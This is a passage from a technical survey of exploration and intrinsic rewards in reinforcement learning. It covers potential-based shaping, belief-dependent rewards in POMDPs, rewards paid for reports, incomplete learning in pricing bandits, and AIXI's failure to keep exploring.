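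Inspection explores strictly more than play. One can imitate a playing agent's history by keeping the inspecting agent's record of the alarm and tossing coins for the colors. One can't imitate an inspecting agent's history from a playing agent's, because after any finite silence, a late alarm and no alarm look the same to the playing agent. An imitation of the startup report must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds. A policy that inspects with probability $s$ has an error of $(1-s)/2$.

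This criterion is defined without reference to a task, but older theorems connect it to the value of information. If one history can be used to imitate another with error $\varepsilon$, an agent that has the first instead of the second loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any later decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. More exploration in this sense therefore gives the agent information that is at least as valuable for every such decision.

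Several popular rewards fail the test:

- A count-based reward gives $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ for an observation the agent has seen $n$ times before. An inspecting agent mostly sees a dark display, so it earns at most about 17 points in 64 steps, while a playing agent can earn about 24. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every maximizer skips inspection.
- A reward for surprise can't distinguish the startup report from noise. The report comes with a random color, which makes four displays equally likely, and play mode also opens with one of four equally likely displays. Both bring 2 bits of surprise, but after that only play mode keeps producing random colors. Every maximizer skips inspection at any discount below 1.
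- *Empowerment* rewards an agent for being able to influence what it will observe. The buttons control the digit on a working display, so every maximizer of discounted or long-run average empowerment keeps the display on.

Viteri and colleagues also built separate small problems for three other rewards. The agent that maximized a reward for varied states never took the informative action. The agent rewarded for varied actions and outcomes took it a third of the time, and the agent rewarded for distinguishable skills took it at most half the time. These examples prove that the failures are possible, but they don't show how common the failures are, because Viteri and colleagues designed the problems.

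### Learning in stages

Rewards based on changes in the agent's belief do better. Viteri and colleagues examine four: information gain; the *Brier* reward, the sum of squared changes in the probabilities; the *absolute* reward, the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities; and the *Hellinger* reward, the sum of squared changes in the probabilities' square roots. With any discount below 1, an agent given any of these rewards chooses inspection on the alarm.

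A second problem distinguishes them. There are 16 equally likely worlds, each a string of four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals only three, one per step. The table shows the undiscounted total rewards.

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
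| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards favor learning less. The absolute reward for one update can't exceed 2, because the probabilities can lose at most 1 in total and gain at most 1 in total. Learning one fair bit earns 1, so learning three in separate updates earns 3. An agent with this reward therefore has an incentive to learn slowly, even if it permanently misses some information as a result. This preference holds for any discount factor from 0.9 to 1. Both rewards had succeeded in the alarm environment, so success in one environment is weak evidence that an intrinsic reward is sound.

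On the alarm without discounting, the information-gain reward gives every policy exactly 2 bits in total, whether or not it inspects, so it provides no reason to inspect. The Brier reward also gives every policy the same total.

Viteri and colleagues show that this can't happen if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability. A policy that explores strictly more then also gains strictly more information in total. The proof uses the average error to bound the worst-case error. If the least likely world has probability $a$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error in any one world is at most $\varepsilon/a$. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller probabilities, so no such $a$ exists. The agent can therefore become nearly certain on average while some late alarm remains undetected.

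They also extend the result to infinite sets that contain their own limiting cases, if the agent's initial entropy is finite. The set of worlds in the alarm example lacks its limiting case, a faulty machine whose display indicates that an alarm will ring, though it never does. The machine resembles this faulty one more closely as the delay grows. If the agent gave the faulty machine some probability, the tie would break, because only inspection, not listening, could distinguish it from a machine with no alarm.

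Viteri and colleagues construct another score directly from the imitation errors, and it rises with every strict improvement in exploration. No algorithm can compute it for every policy, even with two possible worlds. In 22 small planning problems, a short-horizon version of the score beat the Brier reward 18 times and lost twice. The score's practical value is still unclear, because that comparison used the same kind of error the score was built to reduce, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

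### Why the bonuses add up

The tie on the alarm has a general cause. Suppose the hidden fact never changes. Each information gain is then a drop in entropy from one belief to the next, and over $N$ steps everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big[H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\big]=H(b_0)-H(b_N).$$

On average, the agent therefore earns its initial entropy minus its expected final entropy, regardless of the steps in between. In the alarm example, the initial entropy is 2 bits. An agent that waits long enough either hears the alarm or becomes nearly sure that none is coming, so its expected final entropy approaches zero under every policy.

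The cancellation fails if the hidden fact keeps changing. Suppose the tiger moves to a random door before each sound. The agent's uncertainty then returns to 0.693 nats each time, every sound supplies 0.270 nats, and the total information gained has no limit. At any weight on information above 3.7, the agent would listen forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that rewards which cancel in this way are safe to add to an ordinary Markov decision process. *Potential-based shaping* starts from a function $\phi$, called the potential, that says how desirable each state is. A designer might use closeness to a goal. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

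$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s).$$

Without discounting, an agent gains $\phi$ as it approaches the goal and loses the same amount if it turns back, so it can't profit from walking in circles. With discounting, the extra factor $\gamma$ makes the terms cancel as before:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^N\phi(s_N)-\phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't change $\phi(s_0)$. If the task never ends and $\phi$ is bounded, the other term shrinks to zero, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the same.

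Information gain has this form if the belief serves as the state, $\gamma$ is 1, and the potential is

$$\phi(b)=w\,\big[H(b_0)-H(b)\big],$$

which is $w$ times the information gained so far. With discounting, plain information gain lacks the factor $\gamma$ and no longer cancels. Rearranging its discounted sum shows that it amounts to paying the agent $(1-\gamma)\phi$ at every later step for what it knows. The agent then has a reason to learn early, which is why discounting made inspection attractive on the alarm.

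### The term that is left over

Tiger ends when the agent opens a door, so the leftover term $\phi(b_N)$ doesn't shrink to zero. It also depends on the agent's actions, because the agent chooses how certain to be before opening. The information bonus therefore rewards certainty at the end. At 50 points per nat, opening at a lead of three earns 5.2 points from the task and 33.0 from information, while waiting for a lead of four earns 4.2 and 34.3. The second total is slightly higher (38.5 against 38.2), which explains why large weights made even an unlimited planner listen too long.

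The remedy is to set the potential to zero when the episode ends, a method that Lidayan and colleagues take from Grześ (2017). In Tiger, opening a door then subtracts everything the agent has received for information. The bonuses and this deduction add up to zero at any weight, whether the agent opens a door at once or waits for a lead of ten. In the room with the cups, an exact planner would not look under any of them.

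Subtracting the bonuses when the agent opens a door also removes their benefit for the open-loop planner. That planner considers whole sequences of actions that end with opening a door. If it expects to lose every bonus at that point, it again sees no benefit in listening and goes back to averaging −45. The bonus had corrected its behavior by changing which plan scored best. A potential-based bonus can help only an agent that doesn't anticipate the subtraction, such as one whose planning stops before the end or one that is still learning what its actions lead to.

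### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

Ng and colleagues' potentials depend only on the agent's physical state, so they can't represent what it has learned. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the agent's whole history $h_t$, which includes every state, action and reward so far. They work with the Bayes-adaptive MDP, where a learning algorithm is a policy because it picks an action for each history.

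They split the value of being in state $s_t$ with history $h_t$ into two parts. If $h_0$ is the history before the agent has learned anything, then

$$V^*(s_t,h_t)=\underbrace{V^*(s_t,h_t)-V^*(s_t,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{V^*(s_t,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's position would be worth if it had learned nothing. It rises as the agent approaches a goal whose location it already knows. The value of information here is what the agent has gained from its history. Unlike Howard's measure, it compares the agent with one that has learned nothing but can still gather information. In Tiger, the best policy has an expected value of 5.2 at the start and 7.8 once one side leads by two sounds, so the sounds that produced the lead are worth 2.6. The value of information can be negative, for example if the agent has learned that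 its hearing is useless.

This split helps explain why intrinsic rewards succeed or fail. Rewards for novelty and prediction error are proxies for the value of information, and rewards for approaching a goal are proxies for the value of opportunity. Penalties for surprise indicate that some positions are worth less than the agent estimates. Each works as long as it rises and falls with the value it represents. Rewarding prediction error fails with the noisy television because watching it produces large errors but no valuable information.

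Lidayan and colleagues use the term *reward hacking* for when an agent settles on behavior that maximizes the combined reward at the expense of the real one. They prove two results about avoiding it. The first concerns *meta-learning*, in which an outer algorithm searches for a good learning algorithm. Only the outer algorithm receives the extra reward. If that reward is potential-based, with a potential that depends on the history, any learning algorithm that is optimal with it is also optimal without it.

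No other form of extra reward has this guarantee. Suppose that for some transition a bonus gives $\Delta$ more than the matching potential would. One can then build a problem in which a different action is better by $\Delta/2$, and the bonus will reverse the agent's choice. Every other bonus is therefore harmful in some problem, although a particular one does no damage in many others.

The second result concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent improves a policy over many episodes. The agent keeps what it has learned, so setting the potential to zero after each episode would be odd. Lidayan and colleagues instead require a potential that is bounded and never decreases, such as the number of different states the agent has ever visited. Such a potential must level off. Once it can rise by no more than $\varepsilon$, the bonus can make one policy look better than another by at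 most $\varepsilon$, so a policy the algorithm settles on as best for the combined reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for the task. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

They count information gain among the rewards that naturally meet this condition, but certainty can fall, as it does in Tiger when the second sound contradicts the first. Using the greatest certainty reached so far would fix this. They fix the reward for prediction error the same way, using the best accuracy that the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of transitions. Together with an ordinary potential for unfamiliar squares, this reward helped the agent on the row of eight squares find the task reward sooner, and the agent didn't end up watching television.

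### Bandits, levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues tested the first result on a bandit with two arms, one that pays out 90% of the time and one that pays out 10%. The agent has ten pulls, and the outer algorithm trains a neural network to play well across many such bandits. Early in training, the network switches arms too much, so the researchers encouraged it to stick with the first arm that paid out. When they used the number of pulls of that arm as a potential, with the final value set to zero, training sped up and the network still reached the best strategy. The network kept pulling the first winning arm, even when it was the bad one, when they used the same number as a plain reward. This is unsurprising because an agent that wins on its first pull and never switches collects $1+2+\dots+10=55$ points of bonus before discounting, and at most 10 from the task.

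The researchers score strategies by regret, which is 0 for always pulling the better arm and 4 for choosing at random. The best strategy averages about 0.62. It pulls whichever arm currently looks better, because at these payout rates both arms are equally informative. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether a bonus does lasting damage, but not of whether one helps an agent give up reward for information.

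In an experiment with 100 levers, the agent had to search for the only one that gave points, which was worth 10 per pull. With a potential-based bonus that used the number of different levers tried as its potential, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. The experiment compared this with a bonus of ten times the entropy, in nats, of the last ten pulls. Under the entropy bonus, an agent that pulls only the right lever earns 10 points per step, while one that alternates between that lever and another earns an average of 11.9, with 5 from the task and 6.9 from entropy. The agent trained with this bonus kept switching between the right lever and others, so it earned less task reward.

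In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley must reach a flag on one slope. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to build momentum by first climbing the opposite slope. Every step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with three bonuses based on the car's horizontal distance from the bottom, using ten runs for each.

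| Bonus | What the agent learned |
| --- | --- |
| Current distance, as a plain reward | Went farther early on, then avoided the flag |
| Current distance, as a potential | Found no benefit over training without a bonus |
| Greatest distance so far, as a potential | Reached the flag sooner |

The first agent had good reason to avoid the flag. Its bonus was 4 points per unit of distance, so at any distance above 0.25 it earned more than the 1 point it lost per step, and reaching the flag would have ended a profitable episode. The second bonus removed this incentive but took points back whenever the car rolled downhill, which it must do to build momentum. The third never falls, so the car can roll back without losing anything. (The researchers smoothed it, so that one lucky swing didn't use up the whole bonus. When an episode ended early, they also adjusted the final term as if the episode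 had run to 200 steps, so that the length of the episode didn't affect the bonus.)

The second agent shows that a bonus can do no harm and still not help. How much a potential helps depends on how closely it follows the true value of what the agent has and knows. In Tiger, if the potential is the best achievable value itself, an agent that looks only one step ahead calculates a total of 0 for listening at the start and −50 for opening a door. At a lead of three, it calculates 0 for opening and about −0.8 for listening, so it plays the best policy without planning any further. But computing that potential requires solving the whole problem first, so designers use rough substitutes such as the number of levers tried or the greatest distance reached.

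## Tasks in which knowledge is the goal

In the tasks so far, the designer wanted a prize, a worm or a flag, and information was useful only for getting it. Suppose instead that a zookeeper wants to know which door the tiger is behind but doesn't plan to open either. Surveillance, mapping, inspection and medical diagnosis can be like this, because the work is done once somebody knows the answer. We can't use the argument that task reward already makes information valuable to settle such cases until we know what the task reward would be.

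### Same states, different knowledge

In this example, the zookeeper's agent has two actions, listening and stopping. In one episode, it hears three sounds from the left and stops with a belief of 0.995 that the tiger is on the left. In another, it hears left, right, left and stops with a belief of 0.85. The tiger is on the left and the agent takes the same actions in both episodes, so any reward that depends only on states and actions is the same for both, although the agent knows much more after the first.

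Adjusting the rewards can't make the agent listen until it is sure where the tiger is. The keeper has no preference about where the tiger is, so each action must have the same reward for both positions, and the total then depends only on how often the agent listens. If listening has a negative reward, the agent stops at once, and if it has a positive one, the agent listens forever. A sound was valuable on Ramsey's graph because the two doors gave two crossing lines, but here it is worth nothing because stopping gives a single flat line.

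Designers often reward a physical event that usually goes with knowing, such as being in the same room as a target. *From Reactive to Active Sensing* (Veiga and Renoux, 2023) describes a robot that has searched every room but one. The robot can infer where the target is, yet it gets no reward until it goes there. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues) gives a similar example with a hidden object. According to the paper, a designer could put the agent's whole history into the state, but the number of states would grow very quickly. In the Tiger problem, where each listen produces one of two sounds, twenty listens already have about a million possible sequences.

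One can object that information is always a means to something. The keeper presumably has a reason for wanting to know where the tiger is, and a complete model would include that reason. Araya-López and colleagues answer that designers sometimes separate finding out from using what they find, as when they send a robot to explore an area without knowing what to expect. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, add that someone outside the model often makes the later decision. For example, a robot may detect suspicious activity, but a human decides how to react. The objection seems right in principle, but acting on it would require a model of how that human responds to every possible finding.

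### Rewarding the belief

In 2010 Araya-López and colleagues proposed the *ρPOMDP*, which keeps everything in a POMDP except the reward. In an ordinary belief MDP, $\rho(b,a)$ is the average of a reward on states. In a ρPOMDP, it can be any function of the belief and the action, including entropy, which no average of state rewards can reproduce. Two common choices are

$$\rho_{\text{ent}}(b)=\log_2|S|+\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s), \qquad \rho_{\text{dist}}(b)=\lVert b-c\rVert_m,$$

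where $|S|$ is the number of states, $c$ is the belief that makes all states equally likely and $m$ selects the type of distance. In Tiger with $m=1$, both are 0 at a belief of 0.5 and 1 at certainty. At 0.85 the first gives 0.39 and the second 0.70. Yotam and Indelman (2023), in *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees*, add an ordinary reward, which might cover the distance to an obstacle or the effort of moving.

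Suppose the keeper gives the agent 50 points per nat of information when it stops, and the agent still loses 1 point for each sound it listens to. The best policy is to listen until one side leads by three. The agent then gains an average of 33.0 points for information and loses 4.2 by listening, for a total of 28.7. Stopping at once would give it 0.

Both of these belief rewards are convex, and Araya-López and colleagues prove that a convex $\rho$ makes the optimal value convex too. Many solvers rely on this convexity because they store the value function as a set of straight lines, or flat surfaces when there are more than two states, and take the highest one at each belief. Entropy is curved, so the solver replaces it with tangents, which never rise above the true reward. Araya-López and colleagues bound the resulting error and show that it shrinks as the tangents cover the beliefs more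 densely. They needed a special argument for entropy because its slope becomes infinite near certainty.

If $\rho$ is convex, Jensen's inequality also guarantees that a free observation of a fixed fact can't lower its expected value. A reward of another shape doesn't have this guarantee. *rho-POMDPs have Lipschitz-continuous epsilon-optimal value functions* mentions a museum system that receives a reward for each visitor it has located with enough certainty. A similar reward in the tiger problem would be 1 for a final belief of at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Once one door leads by two sounds, the agent has a belief of 0.970 and can stop with a reward of 1. One more sound has a 17% chance of contradicting the others and lowering the belief to 0.85. If the agent had to stop after that sound, its expected reward would fall to 0.83, so it would refuse to listen even if listening were free. *No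 Compromise in Solution Quality* (Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman, 2023) describes newer planners that accept belief rewards of any shape, but with this reward, a better planner would only make the agent refuse more reliably.

### Paying for reports

*Decision-theoretic Planning under Uncertainty with Information Rewards for Active Cooperative Perception* (Spaan, Veiga and Lima, 2015) keeps the ordinary reward function and enlarges the set of actions. At each step, the agent chooses a normal action, such as turning on a camera, and a *prediction action*, a report about the hidden state. In the simplest version, a correct report earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the expected reward for the best report equals the highest probability the agent assigns to any state. Greater certainty therefore raises the expected reward, even though the reward depends only on the state and the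 action.

The designer can also let the agent stay silent for a reward of 0. If a correct report gives $r$ points and a wrong one takes away $l$, reporting beats silence when the agent's probability of being right exceeds

$$\beta=\frac{l}{r+l}.$$

*A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (Renoux, Veiga et al., 2020) describes how designers use this relation to choose the rewards once they have decided how sure the agent should be. With Tiger's reward of 10 for a correct report and penalty of 100 for a wrong one, the threshold is 0.909. Above the threshold, the expected reward for reporting keeps rising as the agent becomes more certain, unlike the museum's reward. At a lead of two, a free extra sound raises the expected reward from 6.7 to 7.8, so the agent accepts it.

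The original Tiger problem already has this form. Opening the right-hand door amounts to reporting that the tiger is on the left, with the prize as the reward for a correct report and the tiger as the penalty for a wrong one. If a keeper rewards a final report on the same terms, the agent listens just as long as before, without any separate reward for information.

Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues prove that the two frameworks are equivalent when $\rho$ is the highest of a finite set of lines or flat surfaces. Each line becomes a report, and the reward for that report in a given state is the line's height at the belief that gives that state probability 1. Conversely, each report defines a line. A policy then has the same expected value in both frameworks, as long as the agent always makes the report with the highest expected immediate reward and reports affect neither the state nor later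 observations.

For example, in a problem with two states, two tangents can approximate negative entropy by touching its curve at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7. Each tangent corresponds to a report with a reward of $\ln 0.7\approx-0.36$ if it is correct and $\ln 0.3\approx-1.20$ if it is wrong. At a belief of 0.85, the better report has an expected reward of −0.48, while the negative entropy is −0.42. The gap is wider at certainty, where the expected reward is −0.36 and the negative entropy is 0.

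More tangents narrow the gap. With a tangent at every belief, the agent reports a probability distribution $q$ and receives $\ln q(s)$, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state $s$. It maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual belief, and that expected reward is exactly the negative entropy of the belief.

Even when knowledge is the goal, the need for an epistemic term depends on whether reports count as actions. If the agent can only move and sense, the reward has to refer to its belief. If it can also report, an ordinary reward is enough for any convex measure of knowledge, and the earlier argument about expected reward still applies. An ordinary reward can't express a measure that isn't convex, because the expected reward of the best report is always a convex function of the agent's belief. For example, a hospital might want a program to avoid learning who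 a patient is, and no reward for the program's best guess could express that.

Reports enlarge the planning problem. With 10 cameras and 2,500 possible positions to report, the planner must compare 25,000 combinations of camera and report. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues avoid most of this work by choosing the camera and the report separately, which is possible because the report does not affect the future. The planner then compares 10 cameras and 2,500 reports.

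### Learning where to look without a belief

Both frameworks normally require the agent to compute its belief. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't compute one. This agent, a *deep anticipatory network*, has one neural network that chooses what to observe and another that predicts the hidden fact from the record of past actions and observations. The predictor learns from examples labelled with the true answer. The network that chooses observations receives a reward of 1 whenever the predictor is right and 0 otherwise.

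They also calculate how far this reward can depart from negative entropy. If there are $n$ possible answers and $\max_i b_i$ is the probability of the likeliest one, then

$$0\;\le\;-H(b)-\Big[\max_i b_i-\ln(e+n-1)\Big]\;\le\;\ln(e+n-1)-1.$$

The logarithm inside the brackets is a constant, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. With two possible answers, the largest error is 0.31 nats, out of the 0.69 nats between complete ignorance and certainty. With 50 possible answers, it is 2.95 out of 3.91, and the error reaches this limit when the agent is certain. The guarantee is therefore weak when there are many possible answers.

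In the Tiger problem, the simple reward can give no credit for useful information. After one sound from the left, a single further sound gives information but can't make "right" the better guess, so it doesn't increase the expected prediction reward. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues propose reducing the error by allowing more kinds of report, including an option to abstain that has the same reward whatever the truth is.

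The simple version still worked well in tests. In one, an agent tracked people through a shopping mall using data from real security cameras. At each step it chose one of ten cameras and predicted a person's position on a 50×50 grid. The agent did better than a trained predictor with randomly chosen cameras, so learning where to look helped. It also beat an agent rewarded for picking a camera that had the person in view, though that agent had no predictor and had to use its raw observations as answers.

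A *particle filter*, which approximates a belief with a sample of possible states, earned less than half as much even with 1,500 samples. The filter's simple model of how people move may explain part of that gap. In another test, the agent uncovered images of handwritten digits one piece at a time. On average, it named the digit correctly at more than 10 of 12 steps, so one or two pieces were often enough.

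### Whose knowledge the reward measures

The keeper's first agent received the full 50 points per nat for its own certainty, even if it had no way to tell the keeper anything. If the goal is for the keeper to know, the reward has to depend on the information that reaches the keeper.

Renoux and colleagues model a robot that patrols a corridor and warns an operator when an alarm turns red. The robot tracks the alarm's color and also estimates what the operator believes about it. It can then commit to a color, which brings a reward if the alarm is that color and the operator believes it is. Nobody measures the operator's belief, so the reward relies on the robot's estimate of it. The designer has to supply the probability that a message arrives and the probability that the operator's belief stays the same without one.

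The size of the rewards also matters. The alarm in their simulation is red about 89% of the time. When they set the threshold for committing at 0.6, the robot could commit to "red" without ever looking at the alarm, and it sent the operator a single message. Thresholds of 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green led to better communication. They intend the robot to commit only if the probability of the color and the probability that the operator agrees are each above the threshold, but the rewards only require the product of the two probabilities to exceed the threshold squared. At 0.6, a robot that is sure of the color would commit even if it thought there was only a 37% chance that the operator agreed.

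A reward for certainty also depends on the agent's model being right. The equivalence between belief rewards and rewards for reports holds for expected values calculated with the same model. If that model is wrong, the two are no longer equivalent, because the belief reward depends on what the agent believes and the report reward depends on where the tiger is. The table compares three agents whose hearing is actually 85% reliable. Certainty earns 50 points per nat, a correct report earns 10, and a wrong one earns −100. The totals include the points lost by listening.

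| Reliability the agent assumes | Average number of sounds | Final guess correct | Total when paid for certainty | Total when paid for a checked report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 4.24 | 99.5% | 28.7 | 5.2 |
| 99% | 2.68 | 97.0% | 31.9 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 1 | 85% | 33.7 | −7.5 |

When the keeper rewards certainty, the most overconfident agent gets the most reward and is wrong most often. If the keeper instead rewards reports that prove correct when checked, that agent gets the least. A planner with a fixed wrong model stops listening just as early under either reward, but the designer can now see the problem from its low score. An agent that learns from its rewards has a reason to listen longer.

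Checking a report requires knowing the truth. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues got it from a labelled dataset, which someone has to prepare before training. An inspector can open a component to see whether it was cracked, but opening every one would defeat the purpose of the inspection. Checking a random sample may be enough. If the keeper checks one report in twenty and multiplies the reward for it by 20, the expected reward for each report stays the same, as long as the agent can't tell which reports the keeper will check. For a cave that nobody else will ever enter, there may be no truth to check against. The designer then has to reward the agent's own certainty and test its sensors and model separately, in places where the answers are known.

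## Too little exploration and too much

An agent that seeks information only to help with a task will eventually stop gathering it. In the Tiger problem, it stops listening once it has heard three more sounds from one side than from the other, and in about one episode in 180 it then opens the door with the tiger behind it. In a task that never ends, the same kind of calculation can leave an agent doing the wrong thing forever, even though it plans perfectly and follows Bayes' rule.

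### A seller who stops experimenting

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated pricing as a bandit problem in which the prices are the options and the seller doesn't know how many customers will buy at each one. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe the question behind this work as whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn everything about demand eventually. Rothschild showed that the answer is generally no.

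A simplified case shows why. A shop earns an average of 5 per customer at its usual price. At a higher price each sale would earn 12, and the owner thinks it equally likely that half the customers would buy and that nobody would. The higher price is therefore worth either 6 per customer or nothing. A single sale would settle the matter. Each refusal lowers the probability that the higher price is the better one, from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5 and 1/9. If $p$ is the current probability, one more try is worthwhile as long as

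$$p\left(6+\frac{0.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)>5.$$

The 6 is what the next customer brings on average if the higher price is good. The other term in the brackets is the lasting gain of 1 per customer, which the owner has a one-half chance of discovering on this try.

| Discount factor | Refusals before the owner gives up | Chance of abandoning a good price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
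| 0.99 | 4 | 6% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.8% |

At any discount factor below 1, the owner gives up on the higher price after a finite number of refusals, so there is always some chance of abandoning a good price. Sales at the usual price give no information about the higher one, so no later evidence can correct the mistake. Economists call this *incomplete learning*, and it depends on discounting. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule for an undiscounted bandit leads to complete learning.

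Rothschild's seller had a fixed list of prices. McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller who can charge any price may also settle permanently on a wrong one. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which the share of customers who buy at price $x$ is either $1.4-0.9x$ or $0.8-0.3x$. Both formulas give one half at a price of 1, so sales at that price don't help the seller tell them apart. A seller who always picks the best price for the next customer alone will charge 1 if they ever put exactly two-thirds probability on the second formula. The belief then stays at two-thirds, and the price never changes again. The seller earns 0.5 per customer, although the right price would bring 0.544 under the first formula or 0.533 under the second.

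That seller is short-sighted, but McLennan found cases in which the price can also settle at the uninformative point under the optimal discounted policy. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who always keeps the two predictions a minimum distance apart finds the right formula exponentially fast. They also describe two variants of the short-sighted policy whose total loss, compared with a seller who knew the formula from the start, stays below a fixed limit no matter how many customers arrive.

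### The caterpillar and the bush

Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 at every step. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush gives −5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, so there is a 90% chance that the bush has nothing to eat and a 10% chance that eating there gives 150 at every step.

If the caterpillar stays, its total discounted reward is $21/(1-\gamma)$. If it goes to look, it will either stay at the bush or come straight back, and its expected total is

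$$-5+\gamma\left[0.1\cdot\frac{150}{1-\gamma}+0.9\left(-5\gamma+\frac{21\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\right)\right].$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, staying is worth 420 and looking is worth 600, so the best policy is to look. With $\gamma=0.5$, staying is worth 42 and looking is worth only 13.6, so the best policy is to stay. The best policy changes at about $\gamma=0.815$. Among a thousand caterpillars impatient enough to stay, about a hundred will spend their lives unaware that the food next to them is seven times as good as their own.

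A patient caterpillar can also stay put if it assumes that it will never revise its plan. Lidayan and colleagues calculate that, at $\gamma=0.95$, such a caterpillar values moving to the bush and remaining there at 280, which is less than the 420 for the weed, because it leaves out the option of coming back. This is a planning error like the open-loop planner's, whereas the impatient caterpillar stays put without making an error.

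### In what sense the agent fails

If the designer shares the agent's prior and discount factor, no policy does better than the impatient caterpillar's on average over all the areas where it might hatch. If it misses a good bush, that is bad luck rather than a failure.

The designer's discount factor often differs from the agent's. Suppose the designer cares about the long run and would use $\gamma=0.95$, but gave the agent a factor of 0.5 to make planning easier. Under the designer's factor, the agent loses an expected 180 points by staying. A reward for information could raise task performance here, but correcting the discount factor is simpler. The reward would have to be large, because eating at the bush provides 0.325 nats of information, one step in the future, so the agent would go only for more than about 175 points per nat.

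The prior may also be out of date. If caterpillars have spread to a forest where half the bushes are good, looking is worth 72 and staying 42, even at $\gamma=0.5$. A caterpillar with the old prior still stays, so it never sees the evidence that its prior is wrong. It would have noticed the error if it had visited even a few bushes.

One way to avoid relying on the prior is to demand that an agent eventually do as well as possible whatever world it is in. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this demand. Let $V^*_\mu$ be the best achievable value in world $\mu$ from the agent's present position, and let $V^\pi_\mu$ be the value of the agent's own policy from there, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every world of a given class,

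$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. The weaker version allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as they become rare enough.

### AIXI stops exploring

The natural candidate for such a guarantee was AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a belief about every world that a computer program could simulate. Roughly speaking, it gives a world $\nu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world, so a world that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. It then follows the policy

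$$\arg\max_\pi \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^\pi_\nu.$$

No real machine can compute AIXI, but it shows what Bayesian planning would do with a prior that rules out almost nothing. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior. It gets no bonus for exploring. It explores when it expects what it learns to bring more reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

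Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it isn't. His theorem covers every Bayes-optimal agent whose prior includes all computable worlds. The key step in the proof is that the agent eventually stops exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that the agent stops because it decides the expected reward doesn't justify exploring further.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with two actions. The safe action always gives 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never working and $1/\big(2(i+1)(i+2)\big)$ to it starting at step $i$. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875 and always playing safe is worth 0.5, so the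 agent should explore. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets 0. It is now 99% sure that the second action will never work, and one more try is worth at most 0.455, so it should never try again. If the second action starts working at step 150, the agent will get 1/2 per step forever when it could have had 1.

The agent in this example at least gathered some evidence first. In 2015, Leike and Hutter constructed priors under which the agent gathers none. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes their *dogmatic prior*, which makes the agent strongly believe that departing from some fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. If the agent gives this belief a probability of 95%, any departure has an expected value of at most 0.05, so the agent will keep to any routine that is worth more. Unlike an agent that assigns the truth a probability of zero, this agent would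 correct itself after a single departure, but it never expects a departure to be worthwhile.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that such a prior can trap AIXI in any loop with a nonzero expected reward. The problem affects Bayesian agents in general if they can make mistakes that they can't undo. In some more forgiving classes of worlds, a Bayes-optimal agent becomes asymptotically optimal if it grows more farsighted without limit. In general, AIXI's optimality is relative to its prior, and its definition doesn't guarantee a good prior.

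### Agents that keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could do what AIXI can't. They restricted themselves to worlds and agents that involve no randomness, and most of their answers are negative:

- For any computable discount function, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.
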